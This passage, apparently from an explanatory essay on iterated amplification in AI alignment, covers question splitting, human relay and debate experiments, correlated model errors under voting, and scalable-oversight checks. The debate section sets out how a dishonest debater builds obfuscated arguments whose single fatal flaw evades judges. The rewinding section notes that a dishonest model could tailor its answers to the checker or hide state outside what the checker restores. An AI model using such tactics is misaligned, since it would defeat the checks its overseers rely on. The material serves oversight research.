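If nobody trains M between applications, the doubling saves no look-ups. Each "copy" that H asks for σ^31 is then another person with further copies, and so on down to the look-ups. Write L(k) for the number of look-ups that exponent k needs. The two rules above give L(2k) = 2L(k) and L(2k+1) = 2L(k) + 1, with L(1) = 1, so L(k) = k. Exponent 63 therefore takes 63 look-ups. One person following the arrows would need just as many, and the tree also needs 31 people to pass the numbers around. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their splits is efficient when run as a plain recursive procedure. The doubling saves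 work once distillation has trained M to give σ^31 in one query, because H then needs only two queries and a look-up.

Splitting can still help without distillation if M is unreliable on long tasks. *Factored Cognition*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% of the time when it worked in separate steps. With three levels, the figures were 1.6% and 17%. Splitting raised accuracy about fourfold at one level and about elevenfold at three, but most of the split answers at three levels were still wrong, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

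### Finding the shortest path

In the permutation task H trusts every reply. The shortest-path task has H test some of them. It uses a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way edges, and the question is how few edges lead from x to y. H can look up whether an edge joins two points, and can also get a random neighbour of x, meaning a point that some edge from x leads to. To find the distance from x to y, H follows these steps:

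1. Look up whether an edge leads from x to y. If it does, answer 1.
2. If not, ask a copy for the first point on the path from x to y. Call the reply z.
3. Look up whether an edge leads from x to z. If not, answer "?", which means that the replies were inconclusive.
4. Ask a copy for the distance d from z to y, and answer d + 1.

Most of the difficulty is in the question about the first point on the path, which has its own procedure. H asks a copy that same question and gets a candidate, z. H then finds a rival candidate, w, either by asking again or by drawing a random neighbour of x, with chance deciding which. H looks up whether the two candidates really are neighbours of x. If neither is, H answers with a random neighbour. If only one is, H answers with that one. If both are, H asks copies how far each lies from y and answers with the closer. (The paper prints this last comparison as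 distance from z, which must be a slip, because z is one of the two candidates.)

For example, suppose x has two neighbours, a and b, and y is two steps from a but five steps from b. A copy proposes b, and the random draw gives a. H compares 2 with 5 and answers a. The resulting distance from x to y is 3, whereas the copy's suggestion would have given 6. The largest graphs in the experiment had 64 points and 128 edges, so a point had two outgoing edges on average and a random draw had a fair chance of finding the better one.

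Unlike halving an exponent, this split does not always produce a smaller question, because finding the first point on a path includes asking a copy for the first point on the same path. People carrying out the whole tree of questions would never finish. The split is still useful because H's answer is on average a little better than the copy's suggestion, so a model that starts with random answers can improve round by round. The tests reject a point that is not a neighbour of x, but they cannot detect a neighbour that is not on a shortest path, and H has no test for the distance d.

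### Comparing two transit systems

H combines the answers in these puzzles by adding, comparing or passing them on, and anyone following the rules would get the same result, whereas two people comparing transit designs might reach different conclusions.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how H could split the transit question. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about the needs of particular groups of passengers, the capacity of the main routes and bottlenecks, and the likely speeds and delays. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance, harm to the city's landscape, and the trade-off between paying now and later. Further splits eventually produce questions that a copy could answer from records, such as what comparable projects cost.

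The trade-off between paying now and paying later depends partly on value judgements. Suppose design A will need 100 million dollars of repairs in thirty years, while design B avoids those repairs but costs 30 million more to build. If future costs count for 2% less with each year of delay, the repairs are equivalent to about 55 million today, and B is cheaper. At 7% a year, they are equivalent to about 13 million, and A is cheaper. Interest rates and the returns on other investments help H choose a rate, but the sketch also lists people's own preferences about time, which nobody can look up.

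In the sketch, this judgement lies three levels below the original question, so a copy may make it and H may see only the reply "B is cheaper". H can ask for the assumptions along with the answer, or keep every value judgement at the top and give copies only factual questions. But H has to notice that the question contains a value judgement before doing either. The hope is that M will learn such judgements from H during training and eventually help to make them.

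### Splitting a document

H can divide a question or divide the material it refers to. Suppose H is asked for the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. Christiano and colleagues suggest that H may be able to split this question without reading the whole document, looking at small parts as needed, until the sub-questions concern isolated facts. H could instead cut up the document, ask a copy the same question about each piece, and merge the answers. A program can do the cutting, because it doesn't require understanding the question.

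Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this second method on whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, from the GPT-3 family, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined a group of summaries, typically ten to thirteen at the first stage, and the model summarised the group. The program and model repeated this until they had one summary of the book. Three levels of recursion were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

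People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. At the higher levels, they worked from the model's summaries of the parts, without reading the book. This is amplification in the sense that the model's earlier outputs helped a person do a job that would otherwise take much longer. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of training data would have cost over fifty times as much if people had needed to read whole books.

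A passage from late in a novel may make little sense by itself, so the model also received the earlier summaries from the same level. Giving it the preceding original text worked less well because that text took up too much of the model's limited input. Even with the earlier summaries, the model often left out important details or missed the wider context, and only about 5% of books got a summary that matched human quality. The fully trained model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* describes the presidency but omits his upbringing, where the best human summary begins. The model is very weak by current standards, but losing context between pieces is a general problem.

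*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates two causes of such losses. Task noise is error that arises because one piece of the text depends on another. Aggregator noise is error in combining the results, which can occur even when a model has handled every piece correctly. Cutting up a text also helps, because models make fewer mistakes on shorter inputs. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when the pieces depend on each other only slightly, as when someone wants the payment date in a long contract. In experiments on retrieval, question answering and summarisation, weak models that each read a piece often beat a stronger model that read everything at once. But the quality of the combining step matters more as the pieces become more connected, and in Amp(M), H does the combining.

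### Experiments with people

Ought's experiments with human workers provide evidence about whether people can split real tasks. The 2018 puzzles could not test this because programs did the splitting. Ought's researchers call the general idea factored cognition, and want each sub-question to be solvable by someone who knows nothing about the larger task.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. In the relay, each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared code window before the next player took over. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved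 four.

This success rate is poor, but 48 hours over 40 problems averages only 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. That is within the range one person would have needed, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players. Many attempts therefore stopped too early to test the relay fairly. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that it is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

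One problem passed through 41 players and remained unsolved, probably because none of them found the one line of code that was wrong. Another player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and, on some problems, spending the whole turn reading. That player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step. For a problem about prime numbers, the step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

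The relay is in some ways harder than Amp(M), because it has no H who keeps track of the problem from beginning to end, and because players lost time to reading that a current language model would do in seconds. The bug is a more serious concern for Amp(M), because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, as the player noted. A copy that sees only one of them would have the same trouble, however fast it reads.

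Ought (2020) then tried a different task, judging an argument that no single judge sees in full. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert built a case for it out of subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was, given the evidence for it. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

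The researchers analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. They compared the full arguments with two shorter versions, one with only the claim and one with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted (%) | Accepted claims that were true (%) | All verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 8 | 100 | 55 |
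| Claim and quotations | 36 | 82 | 65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 42 | 91 | 69 |

The 100% in the first row comes from only two accepted claims. All the figures are also too favorable, because the researchers chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, with a separate rule for each row. Two other rules they tried on the full arguments gave 59% and 55% correct, and calling every claim false would have given 51%. The results also don't show that adding subclaims was better than using quotations alone.

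The best rule for the full arguments took almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23%. In effect, one very doubtful judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This strictness helped because the judges were too trusting, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims.

In one failure that Ought describes, the expert supported the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists by quoting the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. True claims could also be hard to support with a short quotation. For example, a reviewer may show that a film is avant-garde through two paragraphs of description, with no single sentence that would persuade a judge. Both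 problems are cases of task noise, and they arose in reviews about a page long.

The experts who built these arguments had read the whole review and knew whether the claim was true. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge the pieces of an argument, but left open whether H can choose a good split without knowing the answer. The newer studies don't settle this either. The 2025 work on long documents uses a model to plan the split, and Yang and colleagues trained their recursive model on correct splits they had prepared.

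### Questions that resist splitting

Some questions may have no useful split. Christiano calls a policy reachable if some chain of amplifications can attain it. The counterpart for this case is an obstruction, which divides all policies into a lower group and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never gives one at least as good as any policy in the upper group. If amplification cannot reach some policy from some starting point, then an obstruction exists. Its lower group contains the starting point and everything reachable from it, and its upper group contains everything else. Christiano wanted researchers to look both for schemes that reach more policies and for obstructions that prove no scheme can go further.

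The random function f in H's brain gives an obstruction that Christiano could prove. The obstruction's lower group contains every policy that people could build using the values of f on strings short enough to read to H in one session. In the permutation example, H can work out σ^13(x) from thirteen values of σ, but the value of f on a longer string does not follow from its values on any number of shorter ones, so the copies can only guess it.

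Real facts about a person that take longer than a session to emerge could behave like f. Christiano's example is what someone would value after long reflection. He does not consider this obstruction very important, because he thinks a system with a basic grasp of what people want could stay under their control while it learned the rest.

His other example, for which he has no proof, is writing a textbook on general relativity when every person in the tree works for one day and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible to teach such a person the theory in a day. In that case, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understands. The Turing machine proofs show that a group can carry out a computation that no member understands, but the people in those proofs start with a table of rules,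 and the people writing the textbook would have to find the rules themselves. A current model has already read textbooks on general relativity, so for Amp(M) the example now applies better to theories that nobody has worked out yet.

Splitting some questions also takes a great deal of work. Suppose the question is how a certain molecule will behave. H could divide it into the steps of a quantum mechanical simulation, but the simulation might be enormous, and if H doesn't know quantum mechanics, the copies might first have to discover it. Yet a model trained on measurements of many molecules might predict the answer directly, from patterns that nobody can put into words. One reply is that the copies could skip the simulation and use any method they find that predicts well, but if nobody can explain why the method works, H needs some other reason to trust it. Christiano and colleagues accept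 that solving an interesting problem in independent pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. They see this as a reason to let a trained M reach the answer by whatever method it learns.

### Do hard problems split in general?

Critics of this approach, which they usually call problem factorization, argue that experience of teamwork already shows it won't work. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but the critics say they do this by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a hardware problem may disappear when someone realises that the customer wanted something else. An engineer who knew only about the laser would find neither solution. The critics predict that the project would collapse if a hundred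 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten engineers.

The critics also give the example of a business owner who knows what a contract is for and works with a lawyer who knows the law. They expect that an owner with legal training would produce a much better contract than the pair, even though people have had centuries of incentive to make such partnerships work. Amp(M) is in the same position as the pair whenever M has the expertise and H knows the purpose.

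Defenders reply that copies of M should have no office politics. Economic theory gives this some support, because in standard models many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets come from differences in what people want. The critics answer that coordination is hard even among honest people who share a goal, because each knows things the others don't. The relay experiment favours the critics, since the players had little reason to work against each other and still lost whole turns to catching up.

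A stronger reply is that copies of a model are easier to prepare than people. A company has to train each employee in its procedures, but all the copies run the same model, so whoever builds Amp(M) can put great effort into one procedure for wording sub-questions and reporting answers, and then use it with every copy. Most of the relay players had worked on only a few problems and had little chance to develop such a procedure. At least one critic accepts the argument but adds that, if so much depends on the procedure, people should be testing it on human teams.

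Defenders also argue that a deep tree is so large that it might use strategies unlike those of any real organisation. This argument is much less convincing, because nobody could run such a tree and real bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow.

The disagreement is partly about how many problems people need to be able to split. Critics grant that markets and production lines divide some problems very well. But they object that aligning AI through amplification would require splitting nearly every problem that comes up, along with all the resulting sub-problems, and that a single piece people cannot split could block the rest. That is a reasonable objection to relying on amplification for everything. It is weaker against a single use of Amp(M), where H only needs to split the question at hand and can give the whole question to one copy if it cannot be split.

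The size of the pieces depends on how strong M is. With a model like GPT-3, H has to split a question into very small pieces, and context can be lost each time H combines the answers. A stronger M can handle a larger piece, such as the entire cost comparison for a transit system, so H has fewer answers to combine. But each answer then involves more reasoning that H has not seen, which makes mistakes harder for H to find.

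## Keeping the copies' mistakes out of the answer

Even rare mistakes add up when an answer depends on many replies. Suppose H needs ten sub-answers to all be right, and each is right with probability 0.95. If the mistakes are independent, the final answer is right with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If M gets such questions right more than 60% of the time, H would do better by forwarding the original question to M.

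H can instead ask three copies each sub-question and take the majority answer. If each copy is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is about 0.993 for p = 0.95. All ten steps are then right with probability about 0.93. Asking thirty questions instead of ten cuts the failure rate from 40% to 7%.

This overstates the gain from voting because copies of one model share their errors. Suppose that on 3% of sub-questions every copy gives the same wrong answer, and that the other mistakes are independent. If each copy is still right 95% of the time, three votes on each of the ten steps give only about a 0.73 chance that the whole answer is right, and no number of votes can raise that chance above 0.97^10, or about 0.74. On very hard sub-questions, voting lowers accuracy. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35%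 of the time.

### How much models share their mistakes

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often samples from a single model share the same error. They asked trivia and science questions, recorded the model's preferred answer, and sampled fifteen more answers with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers were wrong in the same way. Larger models made far fewer errors where the samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Voting can therefore remove a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. The models in this study date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

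Asking a different model may help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But the paper also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they have different makers and designs.

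Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and measured ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. They convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The paper's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt. Its ρ was 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so any number of judges with that ρ would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A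 majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority is right. A mixed panel of eleven judges, including the small models, provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 paper, derives the reason that more voters stop helping. If N voters are each right with probability p, the share of them who are right has variance

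p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

This shrinks towards zero as N grows if the voters are independent, but only to p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated, so however many vote, there can be questions on which most of them are wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the limit this puts on accuracy, assuming that each voter's error depends partly on a hidden factor that all voters share. For voters who are right 95% of the time, with a correlation of 0.8 between the hidden scores that determine their errors, the majority vote is still wrong on about 3.3% of questions even with an unlimited number of voters.

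A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with fifteen models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. H could use the minority's knowledge only if H had some way to recognise the right answer.

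### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that going from M to Amp(M) tends to make a system less reliable, and that repeating the step could make failure almost certain. He called the remedy reliability amplification. It aims to take a policy that fails with a small probability ε and build one of similar ability that fails much less often.

In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy independently has a small probability ε of being bad, the probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε², and the probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. With one bad copy, picking at random among all three proposals would choose the bad one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of about ε, no better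 than a single copy. The gain therefore depends on whether good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance.

Ordinary voting assumes one correct answer on which all the good copies agree, but three copies asked to design a transit system might produce three different sound designs. Christiano gives the extreme case of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies cannot recognise one another's good answers, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder still, because a copy may not know how to continue a plan that another copy began, so the copies would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. They also need roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others. Arguing also leaves them less time to work on the question.

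Repeated amplification works only if voting removes errors faster than splitting questions adds them. Suppose that each level needs ten correct sub-answers, H takes the majority answer from three attempts at each, and the systems built at one level supply the sub-answers for the next. If mistakes are independent and M fails 5% of the time, the failure rate rises to 7%, then 13%, then 39%. If M fails 1% of the time, the rate falls to 0.3% and then to 0.03%. In this example, the rate falls only if M fails less than about 3.5% of the time.

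Shared errors can spoil the favourable case too. If all copies fail together on just 0.5% of sub-questions, a ten-step answer fails at least 5% of the time. If the resulting systems also share those failures, the next level fails at least 39% of the time. For his scheme, Christiano instead assumes that a good copy behaves well on every input. He treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make such inputs much harder to find.

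### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked on one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

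Their system, MAKER, gave every move to fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each copy saw the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. MAKER kept asking until one reply led every other by k votes. If there is only one rival answer and p is above one half, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

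With p = 0.999, each extra vote required in the lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. A lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues set k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The lead needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation grows as s ln s. Giving each copy several moves at once takes much more computation. The amount rises exponentially with the number of moves per copy, because the copies become less likely to agree on a whole correct sequence.

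Meyerson and colleagues also looked for signs of shared errors. Before the full run, they tested the model twice on 10,000 positions and found no position that it got wrong both times. This was weak evidence against shared errors, because an error rate of about one in a thousand gives only about ten wrong moves per test. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and one move took eighteen rounds to settle. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding replies that were in the wrong format or over 750 tokens long. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

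The experiment supports using votes on small steps that are similar and have one correct answer. It doesn't test H's harder job, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the split was obvious. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the copies proposed and voted on the splits themselves, but that task also has exact answers.

### Using queries well

H can save queries by asking two copies first and a third only if they disagree. When there is only one plausible wrong answer, this gives the same result as always asking three. With p = 0.95, it takes an average of 2.1 queries per step. MAKER's rule also saves queries, because it collects extra votes only on moves where copies disagree.

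H could also return "no answer" whenever two copies disagree, as in the shortest-path puzzle, where H replies "?" after a failed look-up. If errors are independent and p = 0.95, at least 99.7% of the answers on which both copies agree are right. But at least one pair disagrees in 63% of ten-step questions, so H needs some way to supply the missing answers.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses how checks on groups of steps can settle steps that copies leave blank. Suppose a proof has three steps, and a copy has confirmed the first two but returned nothing on the third. A check on whether all three fit together then shows whether the third is right. If two steps were unconfirmed, a pass would confirm both, but a failure would not show which one was wrong. Some groups of steps can stay unresolved however long the copies exchange messages, and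 the paper gives conditions under which extra checks leave no small groups of this kind. Its theory assumes that every non-blank reply is correct, so it does not cover confident mistakes or mistakes that several copies share.

These methods all reveal a problem only when copies disagree or give no answer, so they miss errors that the copies share. H might rephrase the question, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest for steps where the wording happens to confuse the model. Rephrasing is less likely to help when the model has a fact wrong. Hossain and colleagues found on their main dataset that judges with different styles of prompt shared errors just as much as judges with the same style.

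H can test an answer better by reaching it from a different fact. In the salt example, H could ask what percentage of a saturated salt solution is salt by weight. A reply of 26% fits 360 grams of salt in a litre of water, which weighs a kilogram. It doesn't fit 36 grams, which would make the solution less than 4% salt. H would miss the error only if M got both facts wrong in matching ways.

H can best catch the copies' mistakes when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, H can check a copy's proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them. One correct reply among a hundred is then enough, even if the other ninety-nine share an error.

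### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

When H cannot check a sub-answer directly, H can ask for the argument behind it and examine the steps. But when Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In *Debate update*, they call this the obfuscated arguments problem and think it may limit amplification as well as debate.

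One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell which claim is false could find a factor by repeatedly dividing the range.

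Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that testing for a prime is much easier than finding a factor. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that sub-claim with another chosen the same way, and keeps repeating this. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

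Random checks are unlikely to find a single false step in a long argument. If one step in a thousand is false, checking fifty at random finds it only 5% of the time, so the judge learns very little when all fifty pass. A false step can go unnoticed even when nobody is lying, as with some faulty proofs that mathematicians believed for years.

H cannot refuse all long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Two of the honest physics arguments had about thirty steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge sometimes had to be 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. An expert may also know an answer from long experience, which no layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about models, whose short computations may become impossibly long when put into a form that people can judge. If the length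 grew as the cube of the number of steps, a thousand steps would become a billion.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of debate, but their version leaves out many of the cases that concerned Barnes and Christiano, where the model knows something but cannot write out why.

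Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another answer in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the underlying problem as an imbalance of effort, in which an easy dishonest strategy forces the honest side to solve a much harder problem. In the new method, one model, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to choose an estimate to dispute. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 50% without knowing where the factor is. The prover can win only by showing that an estimate is wrong, which requires knowing more about where the factor is.

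The proof that honesty wins requires an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. A true claim without such an argument may still lose. Partly for this reason, one reader who admired the proof thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. That seems right for Amp(M), where H has no guarantee that M's best argument will be stable in this way.

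### Checks with a known chance of finding a mistake

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows what H can conclude from a series of checks when H also makes mistakes. Whoever uses the method must supply limits on how often a false claim can pass each check and how often H carries the check out wrongly. H accepts the claim after enough passes and rejects it at the first failure or when time runs out. The limits must hold whatever the model says, but the checks need not be independent.

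Without doing the whole multiplication, H can test a claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. H picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, works out A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so a false claim passes five such checks with probability at most 1/32.

Now suppose that H makes a mistake on at most 2% of checks. A false claim passes each check at most 52% of the time, and all five at most 3.8% of the time. If the model answers properly, a true claim passes all five at least 90% of the time. With ten checks, these bounds are about 0.15% and 82%. Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give H more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

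The method is much less useful when a false claim has only one flaw. One of the paper's examples is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet a hundred requirements and breaks one, H needs about 300 random checks, with repeats allowed, for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Checking all hundred would be quicker. The guarantee also depends on knowing how often H makes mistakes, which the paper doesn't measure because a second model played H in its simulations. People who trust a model too readily might pass checks that should have failed.

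*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the single flaw by considering only robust computations. Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements, and its result would stay the same if up to 1% of them changed. A model that claims a wrong result must then have misreported more than 10,000 judgements or made a mistake in the rest of the computation. A separate proof covers the rest. To test the judgements, H can check 300 of them at random. If more than 1% are false, this check will miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time. The same 300 checks would be enough for a larger computation, as long as its result also stays the same when up to 1% of the judgements change.

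A dishonest model might still adapt its claims to H's questions. To prevent this, H saves the model's state once it has completed the computation and restores that state before each question. The model then answers each question without access to H's other questions, just as separate copies of M do. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that H doesn't also restore, so H would also have to restore any external memory, like the one in Christiano's universal scheme.

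Guan and colleagues tested the method by replacing the human judge with a program that recognises handwritten digits. The largest computation used 2^26 judgements, about 67 million, while the checker needed a median of only about 76 across the range of sizes. The checker ran faster than the full computation only above about seven million judgements, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. If people had to supply the judgements, the reduction to about 76 would matter far more than the running time.

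The error limit in this test was 2^−40. To meet it with 76 random checks, each check must have roughly a 30% chance of exposing a wrong result, so the computations must have tolerated a very large share of false judgements. But a question that needs ten correct sub-answers fails if even one is wrong. To use this method, H would have to find a way to split the question so that no small group of replies can decide the result, such as an estimate that averages many separate pieces of evidence.

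## Testing whether the amplified system beats the model

H uses time and queries to check replies and take votes. To find out whether this is worthwhile, researchers have to give the same questions to Amp(M) and to simpler systems, and the result depends heavily on which simpler systems they choose.

### What to compare Amp(M) with

The most obvious comparison is with M answering each question once on its own. Suppose M gets 75% of a set of questions right and Amp(M) gets 80%. H must have done something more useful than forwarding every question, so M could learn from Amp(M)'s answers. If Amp(M) got only 71%, M would become worse by imitating it.

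Researchers also need a score for H working alone with the same time and tools, since H may already know the answers or find them without M's help.

Amp(M) could beat both M and H just because it uses more computation. In the software-repair experiment with GPT-5.4 nano, an automatic selector that chose among eight attempts gained about nine points over a single attempt. If a person had directed eight runs of the same model and gained five points, this would look like a success, even though the selector gained more with the same number of runs. A fair test therefore gives M as much computation as all the copies used together, either for one long piece of reasoning or for several attempts and a vote. If Amp(M) still wins, the gain probably comes from how H chose the questions and judged the replies.

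The human side needs the same care, because a panel of people is usually more accurate than one person. Shi and colleagues found that on one set of factual questions, their unassisted panels had more than seven answers per question because they included older data, while the panels with AI help had about three. This made the help look harmful. On another set, their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none of the answers from one of the assisted groups, which accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage. The researchers corrected both errors before publishing.

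### Passing on M's answer

Since H can always pass on M's answer, it might seem that Amp(M) can never be worse than M and that the comparison with M is unnecessary. But a real H decides question by question whether to keep M's answer or replace it, and a replacement can correct a mistake or introduce one:

accuracy of Amp(M) = accuracy of M + share of answers H corrects − share of answers H spoils.

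Data from Shi and colleagues show how much depends on this decision. A Sonnet model from Anthropic answered 65.3% of 3,957 questions correctly. On 12.7% of all the questions, panels of three people working without AI were right and the model was wrong, and the reverse was true on another 15.5%.

If the people's answers had always replaced the model's, accuracy would have fallen to 62.5%. Replacing a random half of the answers would have lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. Someone who always knew which answer to keep would have reached 78.0%.

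H can guarantee matching M by never replacing M's answers, but then H adds nothing, and H has to know beforehand that M is the more accurate of the two.

Knowing how reliable each partner is doesn't solve the problem either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers calibrated partners, whose answers are right 80% of the time when they are 80% confident, for example. It proves that if a rule for combining their answers is guaranteed to do no worse than the less accurate partner, the rule must follow the same partner essentially every time, except when the other is completely certain. The proof covers questions with two possible answers and does not obviously extend to questions with more.

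H and M together can do worse than either alone, even when both are well calibrated. Suppose H is 90% sure on half the questions and 60% sure on the other half, and is right exactly that often. M is always 75% sure and is right 75% of the time, so each is right on 75% of the questions overall. Suppose also that M is right on all the questions where H is 90% sure and on only half of the others. If H answers when 90% sure and gives M's answer when only 60% sure, because M is more confident on those questions, H will be right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 70% overall. To avoid this, H needs to know how often M is right on the questions where H is unsure.

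People seem to be better at judging when to accept a model's advice in fields where they are strong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%, so they would have done better by always accepting the advice. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for Amp(M), because the people who most need M's help may be the worst at deciding when to accept it.

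### The average over many experiments

The hotel review result is closer to the usual one than the bird result. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

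People working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were the better partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combining the two led to a loss on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and to a small gain, which could have been due to chance, on tasks that involved creating something.

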